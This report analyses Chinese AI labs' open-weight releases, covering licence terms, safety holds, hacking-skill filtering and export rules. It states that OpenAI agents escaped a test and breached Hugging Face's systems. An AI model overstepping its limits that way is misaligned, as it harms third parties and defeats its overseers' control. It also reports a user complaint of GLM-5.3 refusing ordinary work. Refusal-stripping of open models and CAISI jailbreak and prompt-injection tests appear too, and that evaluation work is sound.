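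Qwen4-Max is a test of all three explanations. Alibaba launched it without releasing the weights on 16 November, twelve days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xi's speech was still on record and Alibaba still had its cloud business, so neither by itself explains the return to closed weights. Competition can explain it only if Alibaba thought Qwen4-Max was good enough to sell against a free rival. Alibaba seems to decide one model at a time, and to publish the weights when its best model is no better than what others give away, though three decisions are too few to establish a rule.

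### The delays of spring 2026

Chinese labs launched so many models without weights at once in early spring that the launches drew suspicion. AI Productivity and AI-Radar give the same list of these models, which includes MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and both say the labs all made similar promises. AI-Radar adds that many people saw the delays as coordinated.

The two articles are poor evidence that four companies used the same words, and even weaker evidence that the companies agreed to do so. AI-Radar attributes the pattern to observations in the developer community and quotes no full statement from any lab. Both articles probably repeat a single forum discussion.

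Z.ai soon published GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba kept its promise to release smaller models by publishing Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed, which disappointed anyone who had taken "Qwen3.6 will be open" to include the strongest versions. MiniMax published M2.7, but its licence bans commercial use without written permission, according to the blog post *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning.

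If the labs had decided together to stop publishing, they would have acted more alike. DeepSeek and Moonshot also released strong open models in April, which Webster took as a sign that Alibaba was following its own strategy rather than a government instruction. Nobody has offered evidence that the labs agreed to a short pause without agreeing on what would follow, though that remains possible.

China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public, but this rule would not explain why labs kept back the weights of models that were already on sale. A filing needed for the service would normally delay its launch. A separate check on the weights could have held them back, but DeepSeek released V4's weights the same day it launched the model in April, which suggests that no such check applied to every lab.

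Commercial motives fit Alibaba and MiniMax well, since Alibaba began charging for more of its products and MiniMax restricted commercial use. They fit GLM-5.1 less well. Z.ai gave that model away after a wait that may have lasted only a week or two, and its licence lets any competitor sell it. The ordinary explanation for the wait, that engineers were still improving the model, could be true.

The spring delays therefore look like separate decisions that happened to fall in the same few weeks. Such a coincidence is plausible because Chinese labs launch models so often, and because they all faced the same high costs and pressure to earn money.

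### What the licences require

A licence sets out what someone may do with the weights after downloading them. The MIT licence lets people use, change, share and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 gives similar freedom, but it also grants patent rights and requires people to mark the files they change. Neither licence restricts use based on a company's size or whether it competes with the lab.

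Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), used for Kimi K2 in July 2025, adds one condition to the MIT text. A company must prominently display "Kimi K2" in any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The condition requires no fee, but it gives Moonshot publicity.

K3's licence also requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business to make a separate, paid agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. K2's threshold was $20 million per month from a single product. The new threshold is twelve times lower and counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

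Read literally, the K3 clause covers more than hosting. A company that meets both conditions needs the agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". A retailer whose sister company sells access to AI models might need Moonshot's consent to run K3 in its own warehouse software, although a retailer without such an affiliate would not.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max follows the same plan with a higher threshold. It requires attribution at the same levels as K2's, and hosts with more than $50 million in revenue over twelve months need a separate licence. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) explains that hosting includes selling access to the model for answering requests or further training, and that the licence has no geographic limits. The $50 million rule also covers an "AI work assistant", such as a coding tool. Internal use and some single-purpose tools are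 exempt, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

| Licence | Models | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1; GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B; Tencent's Hy3 | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Large products must display the model's name |
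| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Hosts with group revenue above $20 million a year need an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max License | Qwen3.8-Max (text version) | Hosts and work assistants above $50 million a year need a licence |
| MiniMax's terms | MiniMax-M2.7 | Commercial users need written permission |

MiniMax's written terms are the strictest, but TokenFeed reports that the company mainly wanted to restrict businesses that resell API access, and that it admitted this was its first attempt at drafting a model licence. TokenFeed calls the model M1, so the company's explanation may not apply to M2.7.

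### A small firm, a large app and a host

Most of these licences would let a software firm with sales of $5 million a year build a model such as K3 or Qwen3.8-Max into its product for free, provided it can afford the machines to run it. Only MiniMax's terms would require the firm to ask first, and it may prefer a free alternative to waiting for an answer from a company in another country.

Moonshot's and Alibaba's terms would require an app with 150 million monthly users to show the model's name. That might be awkward for a company that presents its AI as its own work or whose customers distrust Chinese software. If the app is a coding assistant with revenue of $80 million a year, it also needs a licence from Alibaba, even if it never sells direct access to the model. Moonshot's K3 clause would apply only if the company or an affiliate also hosts models for others.

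The licences differ most for a hosting company with $40 million in yearly revenue. It can sell GLM-5.2 without contacting Z.ai, and it is still below Alibaba's threshold for Qwen3.8-Max, but it must reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling K3. Moonshot charges up to 30% of what the host earns from the model, according to a source in *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* (Nellis and Baptista). A host that charged Moonshot's list price of $15 per million output tokens would pay Moonshot up to $4.50 of that.

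Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, told Reuters that paying hosts get help with running a model efficiently and early access to the next version. He confirmed that DigitalOcean had a commercial agreement with Moonshot.

### Whether a licence shortens the wait

In principle, a lab that gets a share of other companies' sales should be less anxious to be the only seller, because it could earn about as much from a competitor's sale as from its own. At Z.ai's cloud margin of about 25%, a lab would keep $25 of every $100 in sales after the cost of serving. If another host sold $100 and gave the lab a 30% share, the lab would get $30, and the host would pay for the chips. Moonshot's margins may be different, though, and 30% is the top of the reported range.

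So far, labs have not used these licences to publish weights sooner. The weights for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 came out on launch day under licences that claimed no share of revenue, while those for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, whose licences protect the labs' revenue, came out after launch. The newer models are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that the licences caused the delays.

K3's licence may have contributed, though. Seven hosts were selling the model on the day its weights appeared, and any of them above the threshold needed a signed agreement by then. Lawyers must have spent part of the eleven days on those contracts, unless they had started before the launch. Srinivasan's remark suggests another reason to wait. Customers will pay for early access only while everyone else has to wait, so a lab that sells it has less reason to release the weights publicly on the first day.

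The licences may matter more to whether a lab publishes its flagship at all. Alibaba's reported plan to seek a share of revenue came after it had decided to open Qwen3.8-Max, and Moonshot's licence became public only on 27 July. The licence therefore probably didn't cause Alibaba's reversal, but it did make the reversal easier to carry out. Even so, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed three months later.

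### How far a lab can enforce its terms

The largest companies have taken K3's licence seriously. In late August, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot for the right to host the model, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. All three could have downloaded the files for free a month earlier. Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed deals, and the Chinese company Chinasoft disclosed its own in a regulatory filing. These businesses have reputations and assets to lose in a lawsuit.

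Collecting the right amount is harder because each host records its own usage. A lab that charges by revenue has to trust the host's figures or win the right to inspect them. The talks had not settled data access or how Moonshot would audit the number of tokens each cloud company processed. The hosts may be reluctant to let a Chinese company examine systems that also carry their customers' data.

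A small host that ignores the licence may never come to Moonshot's attention. It could offer K3 under another name, or serve it inside a product where customers see only the answers. The display clause also works only if somebody can tell which model a product uses, and outsiders usually have to guess from how the product behaves. Fortune reports that Cursor, an American coding company, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. In March 2026 users on the forum Hacker News discussed Cursor and quoted the clause, which one of them called "pretty clear-cut".

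Some uses are also hard to classify. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Kimi's terms cover "derivative works", which clearly include a modified copy of the weights. Courts have not settled whether they also include a separate model trained partly on Kimi's answers. Licences can also be mislabelled. NVIDIA's trial page for K3 calls the licence "Modified MIT", a name that Moonshot had dropped for this model.

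The need for a contract creates a separate risk for American hosts. Interconnected points out that the US government might struggle in court to ban the use of freely downloaded weights, which could count as information. A commercial agreement with Moonshot is easier to prohibit. If Washington banned such agreements, a host that respected the licence would have to stop selling K3, even though it still had the files.

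Competition also limits what a lab can demand. The Hacker News user who thought Cursor's duty was clear added that GLM-5 was a great alternative with no such clause. As long as Z.ai and others publish strong models under MIT or Apache terms, a host that finds 30% too expensive can offer one of those instead.

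## Delaying or altering a model for safety

A licence can get Microsoft to negotiate, but it won't stop a criminal who already has the weights, so a lab worried about misuse has to act before it publishes them. It can hold a finished model back for more tests, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, or train a model that is worse at the dangerous task, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro two months later. There is no sign that GLM-5.3 lost any hacking ability during the delay, and K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than the model it replaced.

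### Why the work has to come first

If customers misuse a model through a lab's API, the lab can see it in their requests and close the accounts, add a filter or take the model offline. None of this works on a copy that someone runs on their own machine, and deleting the weights from Hugging Face leaves every earlier download in place. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

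Post-training builds refusals into a model's weights, so they remain when the weights are released, but anyone who has the weights can train them away. On Hugging Face, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Chinese models were the starting point for 38% of all the modified versions, and most of those came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers attribute this to how widely people use Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models.

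The copies also make removal ineffective. One uploader who posted 936 of them has disappeared from Hugging Face since the count, but other people keep copies of the same kinds of models there and on other sites.

These figures count pages on Hugging Face, not distinct models. Among the entries, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and modifying and running a flagship model a hundred times that size takes far more hardware. Most of the applications 10a Labs found that use such models could serve either honest or harmful purposes, and it classified a quarter as explicitly malicious.

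### What GLM-5.2's refusals stopped

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 before anyone had tampered with them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, as a company hosting the model for itself might.

The testers first sent 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

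The evaluators then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, over as many as 300 steps. It never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request doesn't sound malicious. Stricter refusals could also block security testers who have the owner's permission, because they ask for much the same work as intruders.

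GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. The American models had their companies' filters on, so the test compared what users encounter rather than how well each company trained its model to refuse.

GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

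All the misuse tests used only prompts. People can also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily they could misuse it. UK AISI and CAISI also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during their tests.

### GLM-5.3's two-week hold

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more safety evaluation and hardening. The *GLM-5.3* model card states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up the model's post-training, and gives these scores.

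| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find and confirm known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: build an attack on a known flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 293 |

The Italian technology firm noze points out in its article on *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai adjusted the hours in ExploitGym for each model's speed, so they are not clock time. The ExploitBench figures look sound, at least for the older model, because CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own version of the test.

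By these scores, GLM-5.3 matched the closed American models at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. Z.ai drew the same distinction, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But GLM-5.3's largest gains over GLM-5.2 were in exploitation.

Z.ai describes these abilities as "emergent", but it had trained for some of them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the exploitation score also more than doubled, which Z.ai had not planned. The two skills overlap, so a lab that rewards a model for finding flaws has some reason to expect it to get better at exploiting them too.

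Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day through Z.ai's coding subscription and API, but the company reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for selected partners and verified users. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and reported that Z.ai planned to widen the group over time. Both groups probably used the same weights behind different filters. If so, the restriction ended on release day for anyone with enough hardware. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

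Z.ai had delayed weights before, releasing those of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 after the models launched. But Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before. The earlier GLM delays fit his claim, since Z.ai said in the spring that its models needed more work.

### Whether the released model was different

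According to IT之家's article on *GLM-5.3*, Zixuan Li said that Z.ai had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The article dates the release to the evening of 28 August, but Noze says the files were available on 25 August, which would make the wait eleven days.

It is less clear what Z.ai changed in that time. The protections Baptista and Chen list are screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training could affect a downloaded copy, and Z.ai said at the launch that it had already added all of these protections.

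The *GLM-5.3* model card describes no safety tests and no change to the model since launch. The card's cyber scores exactly match the launch figures, and one of its coding scores is dated 14 August. Z.ai probably copied the launch table without rerunning the tests, so the matching scores can't show whether it changed the weights.

Moonshot later tested GLM-5.3 on its own set of exploitation tasks and reported a score of 57.1%. If Z.ai had taught the model to refuse such work in general, the score should have been close to zero. But Moonshot may have tested the hosted version, and the model might have refused an openly malicious request.

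The released model does refuse some requests. In a post on its Hugging Face page titled *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, the user GrizzlyBear5678 complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done. This is only one user's complaint, and it could equally be about refusals from before the launch. Z.ai most likely released a model with much the same abilities and perhaps a few more refusals.

Z.ai also put a safety condition in the licence. A business that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Noze notes that Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. The rule would apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have large security departments, but not to a small host that doesn't vet its customers.

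The two-week hold did not cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times. If Flash shares much of the larger model's skill at exploitation, the hold gave less protection than it seemed to.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed the hacking-related text and vulnerability-research tasks it had found in two stages of K3.1 Pro's training and kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The stages were reinforcement learning and mid-training, in which a lab trains a model on selected material after its first long training run.

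Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not gone through the removal. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

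This is better evidence than Z.ai offered, because it isolates the effect of one measure. If the two versions were otherwise alike, the missing material caused the drop. The loss should also last longer than a trained refusal, because the model would have to be taught the missing skill, whereas removing a refusal exposes an ability it still has. Few people have the machines to run K3.1 Pro at full precision, let alone retrain it, since its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each.

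The comparison doesn't measure how much retraining would restore the score to 90.5%. A well-funded group might find that retraining cheap compared with training a model from scratch. The two scores also don't show whether the filter removed the most damaging skills or a random tenth of them.

Moonshot also started with a model that already had a good deal of hacking knowledge. It made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a large amount of further post-training, according to IT之家. The filter could limit what the model learned during that training, but it didn't remove what K3 had already learned. This helps explain why K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. On ExploitBench, Moonshot reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai had measured K3 at 32.2% in August. The two companies may have run the test differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

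K3.1 Pro still seems to be good at general coding after filtering. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without a coding score for the unfiltered version, though, it isn't clear how much the filter reduced the model's usefulness for legitimate programming.

Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its results on the internal test suggest how it applied that rule. K3.1 Pro scored just below the October update of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, and the unfiltered version would have scored above it. Because the rule is relative to other models, the permitted level rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger one. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had considered risky enough to hold back for two weeks, scored 24 points lower than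 K3.1 Pro on the same test.

Removing data happens during training, so it does not lengthen the wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot's twelve-day gap must have had another cause.

### Whether two weeks can change the outcome

Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If he is right, a two-week hold mainly delays the threat. OpenAI competes with free models, so Brockman has an interest in making this argument. He also had recent evidence of the danger, since OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test and breached Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier.

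Wagner told Reuters that the delay showed Chinese labs were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way. Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield," arguing that defenders need strong open models too.

Delaying a release makes a difference only if the model, or the software that attackers might target, changes in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough to measure a model's hacking ability. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, and the British and American institutes jointly tested it before the end of the month. But a test protects the public only if the lab is prepared to act on a bad result. Z.ai announced an approximate release date together with the evaluation and then kept to it. It could have postponed the release, but it has not said what result would have led it to. A short test can also miss problems that emerge only in longer use, as Anthropic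 found with Mythos Preview.

The argument that the delay gave defenders time to patch their software is stronger in principle. Before the launch, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used its models to look for flaws in open-source software. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. By launch day, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of them, about 2%, and kept the rest private while it notified the projects.

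Maintainers probably did not fix most of the more than 2,000 flaws in two weeks. Security researchers commonly give a project 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and volunteers maintain many of these projects. Some undisclosed flaws may already have been patched, though, because some maintainers had probably known about theirs for weeks. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which could help for much longer than the hold.

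A patch protects people only after they install it. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and its patch, so GLM-5.3's score partly reflects how well it can turn a published fix into an attack on anyone who hasn't updated. A two-week delay would help the operator of a large website, who can update within days, more than a hospital with old equipment.

Holding weights back also hinders defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents after guardrails prevented American models from helping. An investigator who needed to run GLM-5.3 on a private machine in mid-August would have had to wait for the weights.

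The hold probably changed little about what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, but it may have influenced later releases. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before publishing it in November. Z.ai gave no release date for GLM-5.4's weights and said it would finish its safety measures first, which leaves it freer to act on what it finds. MiniMax promised both internal and outside reviews for M4. Outside reviewers would make safety delays more credible, because a lab that publishes no results can call any delay a safety review.

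The Chinese government may have influenced these decisions as much as Z.ai's example did. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology the week before K3.1 Pro's launch. The proposal came too late to affect what Moonshot removed from the training data, unless the company knew beforehand what officials were planning.

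## What the Chinese and US governments do about releases

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese labs have had to register some releases with the Ministry of Commerce before they publish the weights. The ministry has also proposed export licences for the largest models. US officials and members of Congress discussed a ban on Chinese models in the summer. In November, the US government instead adopted a rule that limits Chinese companies' access to chips. Americans can still download the weights of Chinese models.

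### Services and downloads

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and cover services. A company that offers a chatbot or similar product to the public in mainland China generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists a steady series of registrations, including 48 that the regulator announced in March 2026.

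The same rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab doesn't need this registration to upload weights to Hugging Face. A company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on those weights must register. The big labs also have to register their own services in China, but they do so before launch, so registration doesn't lengthen the wait for the weights.

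The rules for services probably still affect the models people download. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, so users abroad get it too.

Rules for downloadable models are at an earlier stage. China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how labs release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The planning ministry has also tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. Ding and Anderson report that in early November it said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers, and that one of its officials wanted security measures built in during development. Labs would do most of that work before launch, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from its training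 data. A standard that required a separate test of the weights could lengthen the wait after launch, but it is too early to know whether the drafters want one.

### Mixed signals in July

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Two of its sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models, according to Transpacifica, which quotes the report. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

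Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that officials suggested punishing leaks or theft of AI technology under national security law. They also discussed tighter limits on who may invest in AI startups. Two sources said officials feared that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in software and target Chinese interests. Beijing therefore seems to have worried about at least two things: losing valuable technology and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Publishing weights is relevant to both.

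On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a promise that open releases would continue whatever the risks, and with Homeland Security Newswire, which says Xi encouraged open source "without conditions". The line is in the first of the speech's four points, and the second calls for stronger risk awareness and for AI that is secure and controllable. Xi also ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates large language models.

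Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models but also wants control over them, and had not yet decided how to balance the two. His reading is better supported than the other one, because it fits the full speech while the other relies on a single line. He also points out that the government could have stopped any of these releases, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

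He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds. Running a large model can take millions of dollars of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a mass audience in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds. In August he said that British and American testers had found the offensive abilities of leading Chinese models well behind the frontier. That finding is less reassuring now, because in October Moonshot reported an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro close to the best closed model's score in August.

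There are also security arguments for openness. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that Chinese government offices, banks and the military can run a model offline on classified data only if they have the weights. A senior engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing the weights adds little risk, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with the largest models, and the United States already has stronger ones. The engineer's employer benefits from open release, however, and the point about computing power is weaker for a criminal group that needs to run only one copy.

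### The October proposal

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. They asked for comments by 15 November. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies would be barred from exporting six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17. The plan was still a draft when Ding and Anderson wrote about it on 17 November.

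The licence requirement would cover a large model's weights, along with its important checkpoints, source code and architecture design. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- The lab used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage or safety.

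No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition in October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max meet the second condition, as do three models launched after the announcement: K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and MiniMax's M4. GLM-5.3 and Tencent's Hy4 have less than half the threshold number of parameters but could still qualify through a ranking. The ministries did not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree, so a lab could have trouble telling whether its model is covered.

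The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the parameter threshold to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The law firm, like ChinaTalk, treats training data as a separate test. On this reading, even a small model trained on important data could need a licence, unless such data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the lab met several other conditions, or the data was legally available to the public.

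The ministries exempt technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 remains outside the controls despite its size. A new flagship can't use that exemption on the day it is released, because its weights weren't already public. For new releases, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences, which would let open-source exports go ahead as soon as the lab registers them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The law firm warns companies not to rely on this until the final rules appear.

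### What registration has done so far

Until the new list takes effect, a company has to register before it transfers any of the 40 technologies abroad or licenses it for use there. On the form, the company must state the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export, which is hard to do for a model that anyone can download for free. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports without a contract, and thinks this may refer to open-source releases. Each company has to judge for itself whether the requirement applies.

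DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays this from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster. The account was trying to calm fears of a Chinese export ban, and it did not identify the models. One may be DeepSeek's 17 October update to V4.1-Flash. The news seems to have reassured investors. MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17% the next day and Z.ai's more than 8%, according to 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*.

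Moonshot's releases allow a rough check of whether registration delays the release of weights. K3.1 Pro is above the parameter threshold and launched a week after the requirement began, but Moonshot waited only a day longer to release its weights than it had with Kimi K3 in July. If Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro, either the paperwork added very little delay or Moonshot completed it during a wait it had already planned.

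ChinaTalk expected the exemption for public technology to encourage labs to rush out their largest models before the rules became final. There is little sign of this. Moonshot kept to its usual schedule, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights the day after the comment period closed, even though the model is above the parameter threshold. The draft may instead have made Alibaba more cautious, but the company had already kept a flagship closed in May, before the ministry proposed the rules.

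### How a rule could lengthen the wait

Under the October proposal, only sending a model's weights abroad would count as an export. Customers abroad could use even a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, because the model would stay in China. A lab could therefore start selling its service immediately, and the wait for permission would delay only the weight release.

| Possible rule | Effect on the wait after launch | Status in late 2026 |
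|---|---|---|
| Registration before export | Time to complete a form | In force since 16 October |
| Export licence | Close to zero if automatic, possibly weeks if not | Official draft, with automatic licences for open-source releases |
| Security review before release | As long as the review takes | Proposed by legal scholars |
| Fixed interval between launch and weights | The length of the interval | Speculation |
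| Closed top tier | The weights never appear | Proposed by legal scholars |

The automatic licence matters a great deal because China's existing regulations give officials up to 30 working days, about six weeks, to decide on an ordinary application to export restricted technology. The median wait for a flagship from July to November was about 12 days. A lab that applied on launch day and waited the full six weeks for a decision would more than triple that, though it could shorten the delay by applying before the launch. Once the list was in force, officials could lengthen the wait without a new law if they stopped licensing open releases automatically.

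Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, has proposed a stricter system. Cheung and Wang report that he presented it in May at a discussion held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic open models would need only a filing. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and labs would in principle not publish models that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer systems would cover most recent Chinese flagship models, since they can all find software flaws to some degree.

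Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on tiers of this kind, but in August they still described the idea as a conversation among scholars and in Party media. Like Chen's scheme, the October draft applies controls only above certain thresholds, but it is much more lenient toward open models, because a lab could publish a frontier model with an automatic licence. Its closest equivalent to a closed tier is the list of prohibited exports, which includes AI for generating malicious code and models trained on the state's most sensitive data, known as core data.

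Neither the October draft nor Chen's proposal includes a fixed interval between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Such a rule could still appeal to officials, because they could watch how paying customers use a model before anyone downloads it. It would also be easy to check, since both dates are public.

The draft could also affect foreign hosts. Labs now give some hosts the weights before publication so that the hosts can prepare. Sending unpublished weights to an American cloud company would be an export to a particular customer, and the promise of automatic licences for open-source releases may not cover it. If it doesn't, labs might publish first and let hosts prepare afterwards, or delay the public release until the hosts had permission. This is an inference from the draft, and the final rules could confirm it or rule it out.

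None of these rules could recall a model that people have already downloaded, although Webster says a company might still take the files down to comply formally. A government that wants to keep a model inside the country has to act before the upload, which may be why the ministry began by asking labs to report exports in advance.

### Proposals in Washington

The US government can quickly restrict a model that an American company runs on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards. A similar letter to Moonshot would have no effect on a copy of K3 in a Texas data centre, because Moonshot doesn't control that copy.

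The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it before it took effect. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the debate had moved to banning open-weight models from particular countries or requiring labels that show where a model was made. According to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit models such as Kimi K3.

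A ban would mainly affect companies that operate openly. Microsoft or DigitalOcean would have to stop selling access to K3, and a software company that had built a product on Qwen would have to replace the model. Individuals could keep using model files they already had, and officials would rarely know. A labelling rule would leave the models legal but require companies to disclose that they use them, which might put off some customers. Cursor, for example, would have had to tell its users that it built a coding agent using Kimi.

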